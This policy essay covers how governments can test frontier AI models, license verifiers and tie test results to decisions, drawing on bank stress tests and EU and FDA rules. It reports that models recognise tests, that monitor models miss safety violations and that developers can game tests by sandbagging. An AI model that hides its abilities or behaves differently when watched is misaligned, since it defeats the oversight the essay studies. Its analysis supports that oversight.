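Suppose a verifier makes $5 million a year in profit from one developer and expects its licence to be worth $50 million over the coming years. It finds a weakness that would take the developer months to repair. If it reports the weakness, it will lose the client, and at least $5 million in profit, to a more lenient rival. If it stays quiet, it might lose the licence. Staying quiet is more profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of $50 million is $5 million.

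The chance could easily be that low. The bill concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and most weaknesses in a company's precautions never lead to one. A verifier might be lenient for years without anyone noticing.

This can happen even if every verifier is honest. If some are stricter than others by temperament, developers will tend to hire the lenient ones, and the strict ones will go out of business. Such differences are likely because, under the bill, a risk is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and two honest experts could disagree widely about whether they do.

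King responds that verifiers will protect their reputations, and that a biased or careless one will lose its licence. He is right that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but a developer could still like a verifier with none of these faults because it is lenient. Preventing leniency therefore depends mainly on the threat of losing the licence.

The bill strengthens the threat by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier finding. In the example, suppose the under secretary repeats one assessment in four and each repeat finds half of the weaknesses that verifiers leave out. If every verifier caught this way loses its licence, the chance of losing it rises to 12.5 per cent, and a verifier no longer gains by staying quiet. The bill doesn't say how often these checks should happen, so the deterrent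 depends on how often the under secretary orders them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, would also report each year on whether the verifiers were independent.

Verifiers would still have some temptation to go easy on their clients, because few companies are big enough to need a verifier and losing one would hurt. The bill's section on verifiers doesn't stop a company from replacing its verifier after a harsh report. It also gives verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few firms might take the job without some immunity, but this protection leaves a merely careless verifier with little to fear beyond losing its licence.

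Changing how verifiers get paid might help more. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the government could assign each one a verifier for a fixed term of several years, so that verifiers couldn't win business by pleasing developers. This would sacrifice much of the competition that King values, and an assigned verifier might know less about a particular company's systems. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, so a levy would not be much of a change.

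Assignment would also give the government more influence over the verifiers, which is a danger too. The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary, who could threaten the licence of a verifier whose reports embarrassed the administration. Expert panels would advise on licences but could not overrule the decision. State attorneys general, whom the administration doesn't control, would make it harder to bury a bad report, because they could sign up to receive the verifiers' reports and could sue developers that broke the rules.

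A government that licenses private verifiers would still need its own laboratory to judge whether their methods are any good. Without its own testers, it would have to ask another private firm. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Commerce Department's centre so that it can supply shared testing methods. An earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its present budget.

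### Auditors chosen by the developer

Auditors are the cheapest arrangement for taxpayers and the easiest to introduce. The White House accord relies on them.

The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly audit of companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety policy, so a company with a weak policy could pass easily. Only the very large developers would have a verifier judge the policy itself.

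The bill bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the company from tying the auditor's pay to the result. (The section on verifiers has no matching ban on result-linked pay and leaves conflicts of interest to the under secretary's rules.) But an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to please the company even if this year's fee is fixed. The company is also allowed to stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents, which protects trade secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check later.

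These audits are still worth having. An accountant's report that a company skipped the tests it had promised to run could be very useful to a regulator, and checking whether tests were run takes much less expertise than judging whether they were good enough.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Some results have to stay secret because they would help an attacker, but outsiders can usually judge a test without knowing the method of attack. AISI published how many times Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, but not instructions for doing it, and its October study describes how Mythos 5 reasoned about its victims. A score can also be sensitive because criminals may use it to choose a model, and this risk is greatest with open-weight models.

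A second team with security clearance can check whether the first team ran its tests properly, and both can keep the details secret. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would provide a similar check for the NSA's benchmark. But voters would still not learn whether officials had ignored a warning, and people who work for the same government may share its reasons for staying quiet.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to meet both needs. The under secretary and the attorney general could see a verifier's full report, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer could remove only what it reasonably needed to, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. If the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad,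 the under secretary would review it within 30 days.

The bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so a journalist could not use one to obtain them. The under secretary settles disputes about what to withhold from a report, but may be embarrassed by its contents. A security-cleared panel outside the department would be a better judge.

How long test results should stay secret depends on the danger. A report on a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, so officials could release cyber results after six months unless they showed that a flaw was still unpatched. No equivalent patch exists for an engineered virus, and a method for making such a virus could stay dangerous for decades. For biological tests, it would make more sense to publish the scores and the trial design but keep any such method secret indefinitely.

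## How a test result becomes a decision

Publishing a test result lets outsiders check it, but someone still has to decide how to respond. A government can decide after seeing the result, or it can set a trigger beforehand, committing itself to act if the result meets a specified condition.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a measure, a threshold, a named decision-maker, a deadline, and a default that takes effect if nobody acts. Suppose Parliament required AISI to run each new frontier model 100 times on a simulated network with active defenders. If the model took over the network in at least 30 runs, the technology secretary would have 14 days to decide whether to limit the model to approved users. If the secretary hadn't decided by then, the limit would take effect.

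The measure is the number of takeovers. The rule would also have to specify the test conditions, such as the token limit, because otherwise a developer and a regulator could get different scores from the same model.

The threshold has to allow for chance. If AISI ran only 10 attempts and set the threshold at 3 successes, a model with a true success rate of 15 per cent would still reach it about 18 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30, that model would almost never reach it. But a model with a true rate of exactly 30 per cent would reach it only about half the time, so officials should set the threshold somewhat below the rate that worries them.

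Naming one decision-maker tells Parliament whom to question afterwards. The deadline matters because a frontier model may have a successor within weeks.

The default outcome matters most when officials are busy or divided. If the FDA doesn't respond, a drug's first human trial can go ahead, but the company can't sell the drug. An AI model stays on sale in the EU unless the European Commission acts.

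Triggers differ in how much they leave to judgment. An automatic trigger takes effect without any further decision. A softer one requires an official to act or publish reasons for not acting. This is often a sensible compromise, because every test has some faults that nobody notices until it produces a strange result. Other results only provide information, as would the reports to Congress under S. 2938. Even under the FRONTIER Act, somebody would have to choose to issue an emergency order.

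### The letter to the prime minister

The most prominent recent example of evidence that only informs is the letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. Much of its evidence concerns companies' use of AI to build better AI. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the letter reports that AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. A German summary, *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), adds an estimate by METR that, as a result, models are improving about twice as fast.

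The letter also covers how hard all this work is to check. AISI found that in 85 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested. When AISI had the model review records of another model's behaviour, it missed 19 per cent of the known safety violations, and 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. ai-monitor reports that an automated monitor on Anthropic's internal platform flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, and that people read about 50 of them.

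De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

Burnham responded by calling for international guardrails. A week after the letter, Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing. Both could cite the letter without contradiction because nobody had said beforehand which findings would justify a law.

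Some of the figures could have served as triggers. If a rule made in January 2026 had required outside monitoring of any company whose AI led more than 20 per cent of its research, Anthropic would have become subject to it between February and August. A yearly review might have missed the whole rise. But Anthropic measured the 26 per cent itself, and a legal duty at 20 per cent would give a company a strong reason to define "led" more narrowly.

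### Why fix the rule beforehand?

People tend to find faults in a test once they dislike its result. When Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, a sceptic could point out that the network had no active defenders. If it had failed every time, someone who feared the model could have said that AISI's limit of 100 million tokens was too low. Both criticisms are fair, but both people could have made them before the test, without knowing which side they would help. A rule fixed before the test gives people a reason to raise their objections then, and makes it harder for them to change the standard later.

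It also helps developers plan. If a company knows that a certain score will restrict its model to approved users, it can build the access controls during training or decide to train a different model.

One objection to fixed rules is that developers could game them. A developer could train a model on tasks like those in the test, so that officials misread its score. It could also train the model to do badly at one kind of hacking, then let customers restore the ability with further training. Models' ability to recognise tests is another problem for any trigger based on behaviour, as AISI's figure of 85 per cent suggests.

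Testers can make gaming harder by publishing the rule but keeping the tasks secret and changing them often. They can also measure the same danger in several ways and retest some models after release. These steps won't stop all gaming, but developers can also game a system without triggers, for instance by lobbying the minister who reads the report, and outsiders are less likely to notice that.

Officials can game a trigger too. If a bad result would oblige the Treasury to spend £50 million, the Treasury has a reason to leave the test out of next year's budget. The law should therefore specify when the testing has to happen, as well as what follows from it.

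A deeper objection is that governments would be choosing thresholds in ignorance, because nobody knows whether 30 takeovers in 100 attempts is the point at which a model becomes too dangerous for general release. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology, and that rules for poorly understood risks often turn out useless or harmful. They mention a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Regulatory regimes are also hard to change. Winter and Bullock would rather give well-informed officials flexible powers.

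This is a good argument against permanent thresholds with drastic consequences. It is weaker against a threshold that expires after a year, or one that only triggers a longer test. A government could start with modest consequences and make them stricter as it learns which scores precede harm. It should make any changes before it sees the next model's results, since a threshold that officials can adjust afterwards doesn't commit them to much.

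Flexible powers also require someone to choose a threshold without knowing where it should be. An official who decides whether a particular score is too high is choosing one, with less time and more pressure from the developer than someone who sets it in advance.

### When is a test worth waiting for?

A trigger is useful only if the test result should change the decision. That depends on how accurate the test is, how likely the system was to be dangerous before the test, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

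Suppose that 5 per cent of new models are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would on average look like this:

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | About 30% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 | About 1.2% |

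A positive result raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to about 1.2 per cent. Even after a positive result the model is probably safe, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms outnumber real detections.

Suppose that restricting a model causes a loss of 1 unit, and that a dangerous model causes a loss of 10 units unless the government restricts it. Restriction is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. Without a test, the chance is 5 per cent, so the government should leave the model unrestricted and accept an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units.

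With the test, the government restricts the flagged models, which costs 0.135 on average. One per cent of all models are dangerous but not flagged, which adds an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The total is 0.235, less than half the cost without the test. The test saves 0.265 per model, so that is the most it is worth paying for.

The answer changes if a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100. Restriction is then justified when the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, and even a negative result leaves the chance at 1.2 per cent. The government should restrict the model whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision.

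| Policy | Expected cost if the loss is 10 | Expected cost if the loss is 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never restrict | 0.5 | 5 |
| Always restrict | 1 | 1 |
| Restrict only flagged models | 0.235 | 1.135 |

With these error rates, the test can change a sensible decision only if the loss is between about 3.4 and 87 times the cost of restriction. If the loss is smaller, restriction isn't worthwhile even after a positive result, and if it is larger, restriction is worthwhile even after a negative one. The test is most valuable when the loss is 20 times the cost of restriction, because restricting and not restricting would then have the same expected cost without the test.

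People who want to wait for evidence before regulating are right to wait if the evidence could change the decision, as it does when the possible loss is 10 times the cost of restriction. If they believe the possible loss is 100 times that cost, they should explain which test result would persuade them not to restrict. If no result from the available test could persuade them, waiting for it doesn't help.

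Testing can still be useful for catastrophic risks, but the test in the example would have to be better. If it caught at least 83 per cent of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, a negative result would justify release even with a loss of 100. With a loss of 1,000, it would have to catch more than 98 per cent. Few existing tests of AI models have a known detection rate, because researchers don't have a large collection of models known to be dangerous.

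The government must also decide whether the model stays on sale during the test. At a loss of 10, the 5 per cent chance of danger is below the 10 per cent break-even point, so the model could stay on sale. At a loss of 100, the same chance is far above the 1 per cent break-even point, so the government should hold the model back until a good enough test clears it. The same reasoning can therefore support testing before regulation in the first case and approval regulation in the second. This reasoning assumes that the government can start restricting a model after its release, which isn't true of open-weight models.

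People will disagree about the 5 per cent. The two senators put the chance of a dangerous model at 1 and 30 per cent. With a loss of 10, a positive result raises the first senator's estimate only to about 7.5 per cent, still too low to support restriction. A negative result lowers the second senator's to about 8.7 per cent, just low enough to support release. So they would vote the same way after a negative result but still disagree after a positive one. A second positive result would raise the first senator's estimate to about 39 per cent if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. Running the same test again might not raise it that far, because it could repeat the same mistake.

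Restricting a model rarely prevents all of the harm, and danger is a matter of degree. Nobody has good figures for the cost of restricting a frontier model. But a legislator who wrote down rough numbers would at least find out whether the disagreement was about the danger, the test, or the cost of restriction.

### The bank stress tests of 2009

American bank supervisors used a trigger with all five parts in 2009. During the financial crisis, investors didn't know which large banks could survive if the recession got worse. The supervisors examined the 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time. Bernanke (2009), then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in his speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the aim was to ensure that the banks could absorb losses if the economy did worse than expected.

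The test measured capital, which is roughly what would be left for a bank's owners after it paid its debts. Losses reduce capital before they reach depositors. For each bank, supervisors estimated the losses it would suffer in a "more adverse" economy and the resources it had to absorb them. They wanted the bank to have core capital of at least 4 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk, at the end of 2010. A bank projected to have less had to make up the difference. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains that a bank with enough capital could withstand the losses and keep lending.

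The supervisors published each bank's results on 7 May. Newspaper headlines that beSpacific collected at the time put the possible losses at up to $599 billion and the shortfall at $75 billion across ten banks. Each of the ten had until 8 June to produce a detailed plan and until 9 November to carry it out, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment of 19 Bank* (2009).

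The Treasury's Capital Assistance Program offered public money to banks that could not raise enough from investors. The Federal Reserve (2009) called the program a bridge to private capital. Nine of the ten banks met their targets by the November deadline. Only GMAC, a car lender, needed more money from the Treasury.

The backstop probably made supervisors more honest about the test results. If they had announced that a bank was $30 billion short and offered no help, they might have started the panic they were trying to prevent, giving them a reason to find a smaller gap. A testing institute faces similar pressure when it finds that a new model can break into hospital computers. Its government can publish the warning more easily if it has already set aside money for the repairs.

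The tests became annual. Banks have since complained that the Federal Reserve's models were too secret and that their own capital requirements changed too erratically from year to year. Industry groups sued in December 2024. Critics of the banks, however, worry that a bank that knows the scenario and the model in advance can prepare for the test instead of for a recession, for example by buying assets whose risk the model underestimates.

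*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' capital fell less under the June 2026 test than in any year since 2020. The result did not change the banks' capital requirements, because the Federal Reserve had frozen them while it considered reforms. So even a well-established rule that ties a decision to a test result lasts only as long as the authority behind it wants to keep it.

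The board adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the public will be able to comment on the scenarios and models every year, and that the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, in Chinese) says that the averaging starts in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve year-to-year swings in requirements. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, called the exercise increasingly hollow. He would use it to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions instead of to set capital requirements.

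Averaging a new model's score with its predecessor's would be a poor choice for frontier models. If the new model is far better at hacking, the average would show only half of the improvement, just when officials most need to see it. Public comment is more promising, provided it covers the rule and the type of test while the tasks stay secret.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that a bank's shortfall and its remedy are both sums of money. A bank that is $5 billion short has to find $5 billion, but a score of 40 takeovers in 100 attempts can't be converted into an amount of anything that would make the model safe. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, is an attempt to adapt bank risk rules to AI agents. Banks estimate expected loss by multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults, the share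 of the loan they would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance that an agent does something harmful, how severe the harm is, and how far it spreads.

They conclude that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. A bank's spare money can cover a bad mortgage or a bad currency trade equally well, but no reserve can bring back a stolen secret or undo a death. Detecting irreversible harm afterwards doesn't help either, so in their model only prevention works, such as never giving the agent the ability to cause it. This follows partly from their assumption that a reviewer can't stop the irreversible action in time. Where a reviewer can, as the software maintainer did in AISI's July incident, monitoring has some value. Still, a test result will usually have to trigger a particular precaution, and somebody has to decide beforehand which precaution each result triggers.

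### Britain's promise of 2024

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that British ministers planned to publish "key tests" soon for deciding when to pass new laws on powerful AI models. New laws could be triggered if the new institute, now AISI, failed to identify risks, or if AI companies failed to keep their voluntary commitments. An insider also mentioned resistance to future requests, such as requests for access to a model's code.

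Oddly, these triggers did not include a test result showing that a model was dangerous. If the institute missed a risk, ministers would probably find out only when the harm occurred, and would then have to start legislating. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had told MPs that a law takes about a year on average, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, worried that the government was learning to assess risks while "leaving itself powerless to do anything about those risks". *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a report that AI companies wanted to know how long the government's tests would take and what would happen if they found a fault.

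The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) set out the promised conditions in February. Ministers would consider binding rules if existing measures were no longer adequate, existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and they had found targeted measures that would help. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures properly, and be confident that new rules would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

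These are reasonable considerations before passing a law, but they don't require the government to act. None has a numerical threshold or a deadline, the ministers who would have to act also judge whether the conditions are met, and doing nothing has no consequence. The document's summary says that the government would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", a standard general enough to apply to almost any law.

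The paper proposed using thresholds, based on training compute and on tests of capability in risky areas, to decide which developers future rules would cover. It left open when those rules should be introduced. It listed questions for later, including whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release, and said an update would follow by the end of 2024.

By May 2024, the institute lacked access to some new models. On a plain reading, this meant that companies had failed to keep a voluntary commitment, which was one of the triggers in the January report, but no law followed. Sunak's government could say that it still had enough confidence in the voluntary system, and nobody could disprove this because it had never said how much confidence was enough. The government lost the general election in July, before the update was due. Its Labour successor planned a frontier AI bill,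 but that did not become law either.

Vague conditions left ministers free to respond to things they had not foreseen. In early 2024, when testing had barely begun, a precise threshold might well have been a bad one. But the government could have set precise conditions where no technical knowledge was needed. For example, it could have promised to name, within 30 days, any company that refused a test, and to bring a bill on access to a vote if two companies refused in the same year.

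### Spending as a response

After a bad test result, the government can restrict the model, but it can also spend money to make the model less harmful. Spending usually faces less opposition because it doesn't stop anybody from selling anything, and the threshold for it should be lower.

In the worked example, suppose that repairing hospital and council computers costs 0.1 and would cut a loss of 10 to 5. The repairs are worth their cost if the chance of danger is above 0.1/5, or 2 per cent. The chance is 5 per cent before any test, so the government should start the repairs at once. Only a negative result, which lowers the chance to 1.2 per cent, would be a reason to stop.

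Some spending is therefore better not tied to a particular test score, and Burnham's government has funded some work this way. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the last Spending Review provided £200 million, and the Budget has added £500 million for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of public services such as schools.

Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on heavy regulation but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They argue that a government that starts only once the danger is obvious will be too late to respond in proportion. They would accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money on a given measure, since AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

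The point about timing is persuasive. A trigger can release money in a day, but training a biologist and getting them a security clearance takes much longer. The argument for almost unlimited spending is weaker, because a small pool of experts can use only so much money, and hiring them for one project takes them away from another. The argument also assumes the spending does no harm, which may be false if a government pays for research that makes models more capable.

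Triggers are more useful for extra spending on top of that permanent capacity. The following examples are hypothetical:

| Result | What the money pays for | Who decides, and by when | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model takes over a defended network in at least 10 of 100 attempts | Urgent repairs to hospital, council and utility systems | The chancellor, within 14 days | The Treasury releases a sum that Parliament has already approved |
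| Models suspect a test in more than half of runs | Research on tests that models can't recognise, and on checking behaviour in other ways | The science minister, within 60 days | The national research funder opens a competition for grants |
| The institute can't complete its planned tests on two frontier models in a row | More testers, computers and secure laboratories | The technology secretary, within 30 days | The institute's budget rises by a tenth |

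AISI's figure of 85 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra would already have set off the research trigger. The hacking threshold is lower than the threshold for restricting a model because unnecessary repairs do little harm and still benefit the hospitals.

Money can distort testing as well. If alarming results brought the institute a larger budget, its staff would have a reason to produce them and critics would have a reason to doubt them. The repair money should therefore go to hospitals and councils, and the research grants to people outside the institute. The trigger for testing capacity is the hardest to protect from this distortion, because the institute would gain funding by falling behind. An outside auditor would have to check whether the institute ran out of time because it had too few people or because it managed them badly.

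## How to handle systems that change after release

A trigger applies to the version of a model that the testers examined. By the time the Treasury pays for repairs, the developer may have trained the model further, or customers may have connected it to new tools. A change is material if it may invalidate the old test results. Officials need a way to spot material changes without repeating every test whenever a developer edits a line of instructions.

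### What can change

| What changes | Who controls it | Old results it undermines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's parameters | The developer, unless the weights are public | Potentially all of them |
| Its instructions and filters | Mostly the developer, though business customers often add instructions | Results on safeguards and behaviour |
| The tools and software around it | The developer in its own products, customers in theirs | Results on long tasks, and on behaviour, because the model can do more |
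| The computing power spent on each answer | The developer sets the limits and the price, and users choose within them | Low scores for ability |
| The methods users discover | Nobody | Results on safeguards, and low scores for ability |

Some changes to a model, such as storing it in another file format, cannot alter its behaviour, according to *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Better prompts and new tools don't alter the model itself, but they may improve its performance. Further training does alter the model, as does compressing it to run more cheaply.

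A law that covered only changes to the model would therefore miss a developer's decision to give an old model a web browser and a payment card. It would also miss the case in the last row of the table, since a trick for getting round a filter can spread online in a day and make the old safeguard results misleading, even though the developer has changed nothing.

### One model, different scores

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one solved the Cooling Tower range. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners. Officials who relied on AISI's first result would have underestimated the model that partners were using. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

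Scores can also rise when the parameters stay the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine, hacking and general expert knowledge, with far more tokens than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the token limit rose from a typical 64,000 to 5 million. The researchers also had models summarise their earlier work so that they could keep going, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

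Larger budgets substantially improved scores on several tests, including those for hacking and mathematics. With large budgets, newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks than older ones, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate each new generation more than the one before. The researchers used simple methods, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

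In some runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. That is fairly realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked. It is less realistic for growing a virus, where a novice may wait days to learn that a step has failed.

McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report how scores rise with computing power instead of a single number. Such a curve would stay useful for longer than a single score. If a report gives a model's hacking score at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, and the price of tokens then falls by 90%, an official can see roughly what an attacker with the same budget can now do. The official would need a new test only if the attacker could now afford more tokens than the testers had tried.

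### Defining a material change

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one. Testers can measure its behaviour directly or use a proxy, such as how much computing or data went into the modification. Proxies are quicker and cheaper, but somebody first has to show that they predict changes in behaviour.

To measure change directly, the study recommends scoring both versions on broad abilities and adding up the differences. This suits the EU's need to know whether a general-purpose model has changed as a whole, but is less suited to testing for particular dangers. Suppose one update raises a model's scores on five dangerous tasks by 4 points each, while another raises only its hacking score, by 20 points. Both add up to 20, but the second should worry officials more, so a state testing programme would do better to look at the largest single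 rise.

It should also measure that rise from the last version it tested in full. If the limit is 5 points and each update adds 4, no update exceeds the limit when testers compare it with the one before, even though the second update is already 8 points above the last fully tested version.

Another measure compares two versions' answers question by question. If they agree on 90 per cent of answers, and two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree on 60 per cent by chance, the similarity score is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.75. A score of 1 means the versions always make the same choice. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this method less suitable for general-purpose models, because the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. This matters less for a government that already knows which dangers it wants to test for. But the score shows only that the answers have changed,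 so testers would still have to find out whether the new ones are more dangerous.

The study treats thresholds as a policy choice and sets none. A workable rule might combine measurement with a short list of changes that always count as material, such as new permission to spend money, the removal of a filter, or a tenfold increase in the tokens a user can buy for one task.

### The EU's one-third rule

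The European Union uses computing power as a proxy to decide when somebody who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modifier normally becomes the modified model's "provider" if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25.

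If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Oddly, if the original model took 10^26 operations, a modifier who didn't know this and couldn't estimate it would face a limit ten times lower than the ordinary one of about 3.3 × 10^25.

Someone who becomes a model's new provider by modifying it must supply documents only about the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks.

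The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications reach the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage because most businesses can adapt a model without taking on its developer's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

The rule is more useful for dividing up paperwork than for finding danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to build it, so anyone who did this would stay far below the limit. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns more broadly that computing thresholds may quickly become a poor guide to risk as small specialised models and further training improve. The systemic-risk threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in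 April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

When the original developer changes its own model, the European Commission treats every later version as part of the same model, starting from the first large training run. The developer has to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks for as long as the model exists, and doesn't get a new set of duties with each update. This avoids arguments about which update counts as a new model, but it also means that no particular update obliges anyone outside the company to examine the model.

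In another part of the AI Act, a change can bring an old system under the law for the first time. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start in December 2027. They will cover systems already in service by then only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The owner of an old recruitment tool therefore has a reason not to change the design significantly, even to make the tool fairer. Any rule that imposes new duties when a system changes can discourage safety improvements.

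### Thirty days of review every six weeks

The models that McFadyen and colleagues tested include six from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every six weeks. If each had gone through a 30-day review, the longest that Executive Order 14409 allows, OpenAI would have had a model under review for 30 days out of every 42, or about 71 per cent of the time.

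During a 30-day review, the developer could still work on its next model, and customers could keep using the current one. But every improvement, including repairs to safeguards, would reach customers a month late. If the developer had to finish each review before starting the next update, its update cycle would grow from 42 days to 72, reducing releases from nearly nine a year to about five.

The testers would have a harder time because five developers on this schedule would send them more than 43 updates a year, with three or four under review on a typical day. Developers also change instructions and filters between releases. If one developer did so every week and each change needed 30 days of review, that developer alone would have more than four versions under review at once.

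Sorting the updates would remove most of the delay. If two updates a year were material and got the full 30 days, and the others got a three-day check, the developer would be under review for about 80 days a year, or 22 per cent of the time. It would be hard to make sure the three-day check catches the updates that need a longer review.

### Short tests for small changes

Software companies use regression tests to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A testing programme could do the same by giving the old and new versions of a model the same harmful requests and comparing how often each complies.

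If the old version complies with 2 per cent of test requests, and testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 4 per cent, they can use the formula for uplift trials to work out how many requests they need. The answer is about 1,140 for each version, which software can send in an afternoon.

False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. If a check covered 20 separate dangers, each at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the results were independent, a harmless update would have a 64 per cent chance of causing at least one false alarm. Most harmless updates would then get an unnecessary full review, or staff would learn to ignore the alarms. Testers can lower the overall chance to about 5 per cent by using a level of 0.25 per cent for each danger, but each comparison then needs about 2,200 requests.

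A regression test can find only the problems its designers thought of. If an update gives a model an ability that no model had before, the old questions may show no difference. Testers should set aside a day or two for open-ended red-teaming, even when the update looks small.

Urgent repairs need a different rule. A developer that learns of a hole in a filter should close it the same day and let the testers check the repair afterwards. Waiting even three days would only help the people exploiting it. The exception should cover only changes that add restrictions, or a company could call any change a repair.

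### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers want to retrain these devices on new data, but a significant change would normally require a new application. In 2022 Congress confirmed another route, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

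The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) ask for three parts:

- a description of each change the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing it, which covers the data, the retraining, the standard the new version must meet, and how users will hear about it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

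The plan should contain only a few specific changes, and the manufacturer must be able to test each one. The changes must keep the device within its intended use and at least as safe and effective as before. A manufacturer that wants to alter the plan generally has to submit a new application.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. The plan for this system allows the manufacturer to make detection faster, as long as accuracy stays above a stated level. A retrained version that is 20 per cent faster and equally accurate can go into use without a new application. A version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

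*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original. The developers used no patient's data for both training and testing, and they checked that the update performed no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients.

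A plan for changes after release is optional, and most manufacturers still do without one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 17 per cent, had a plan.

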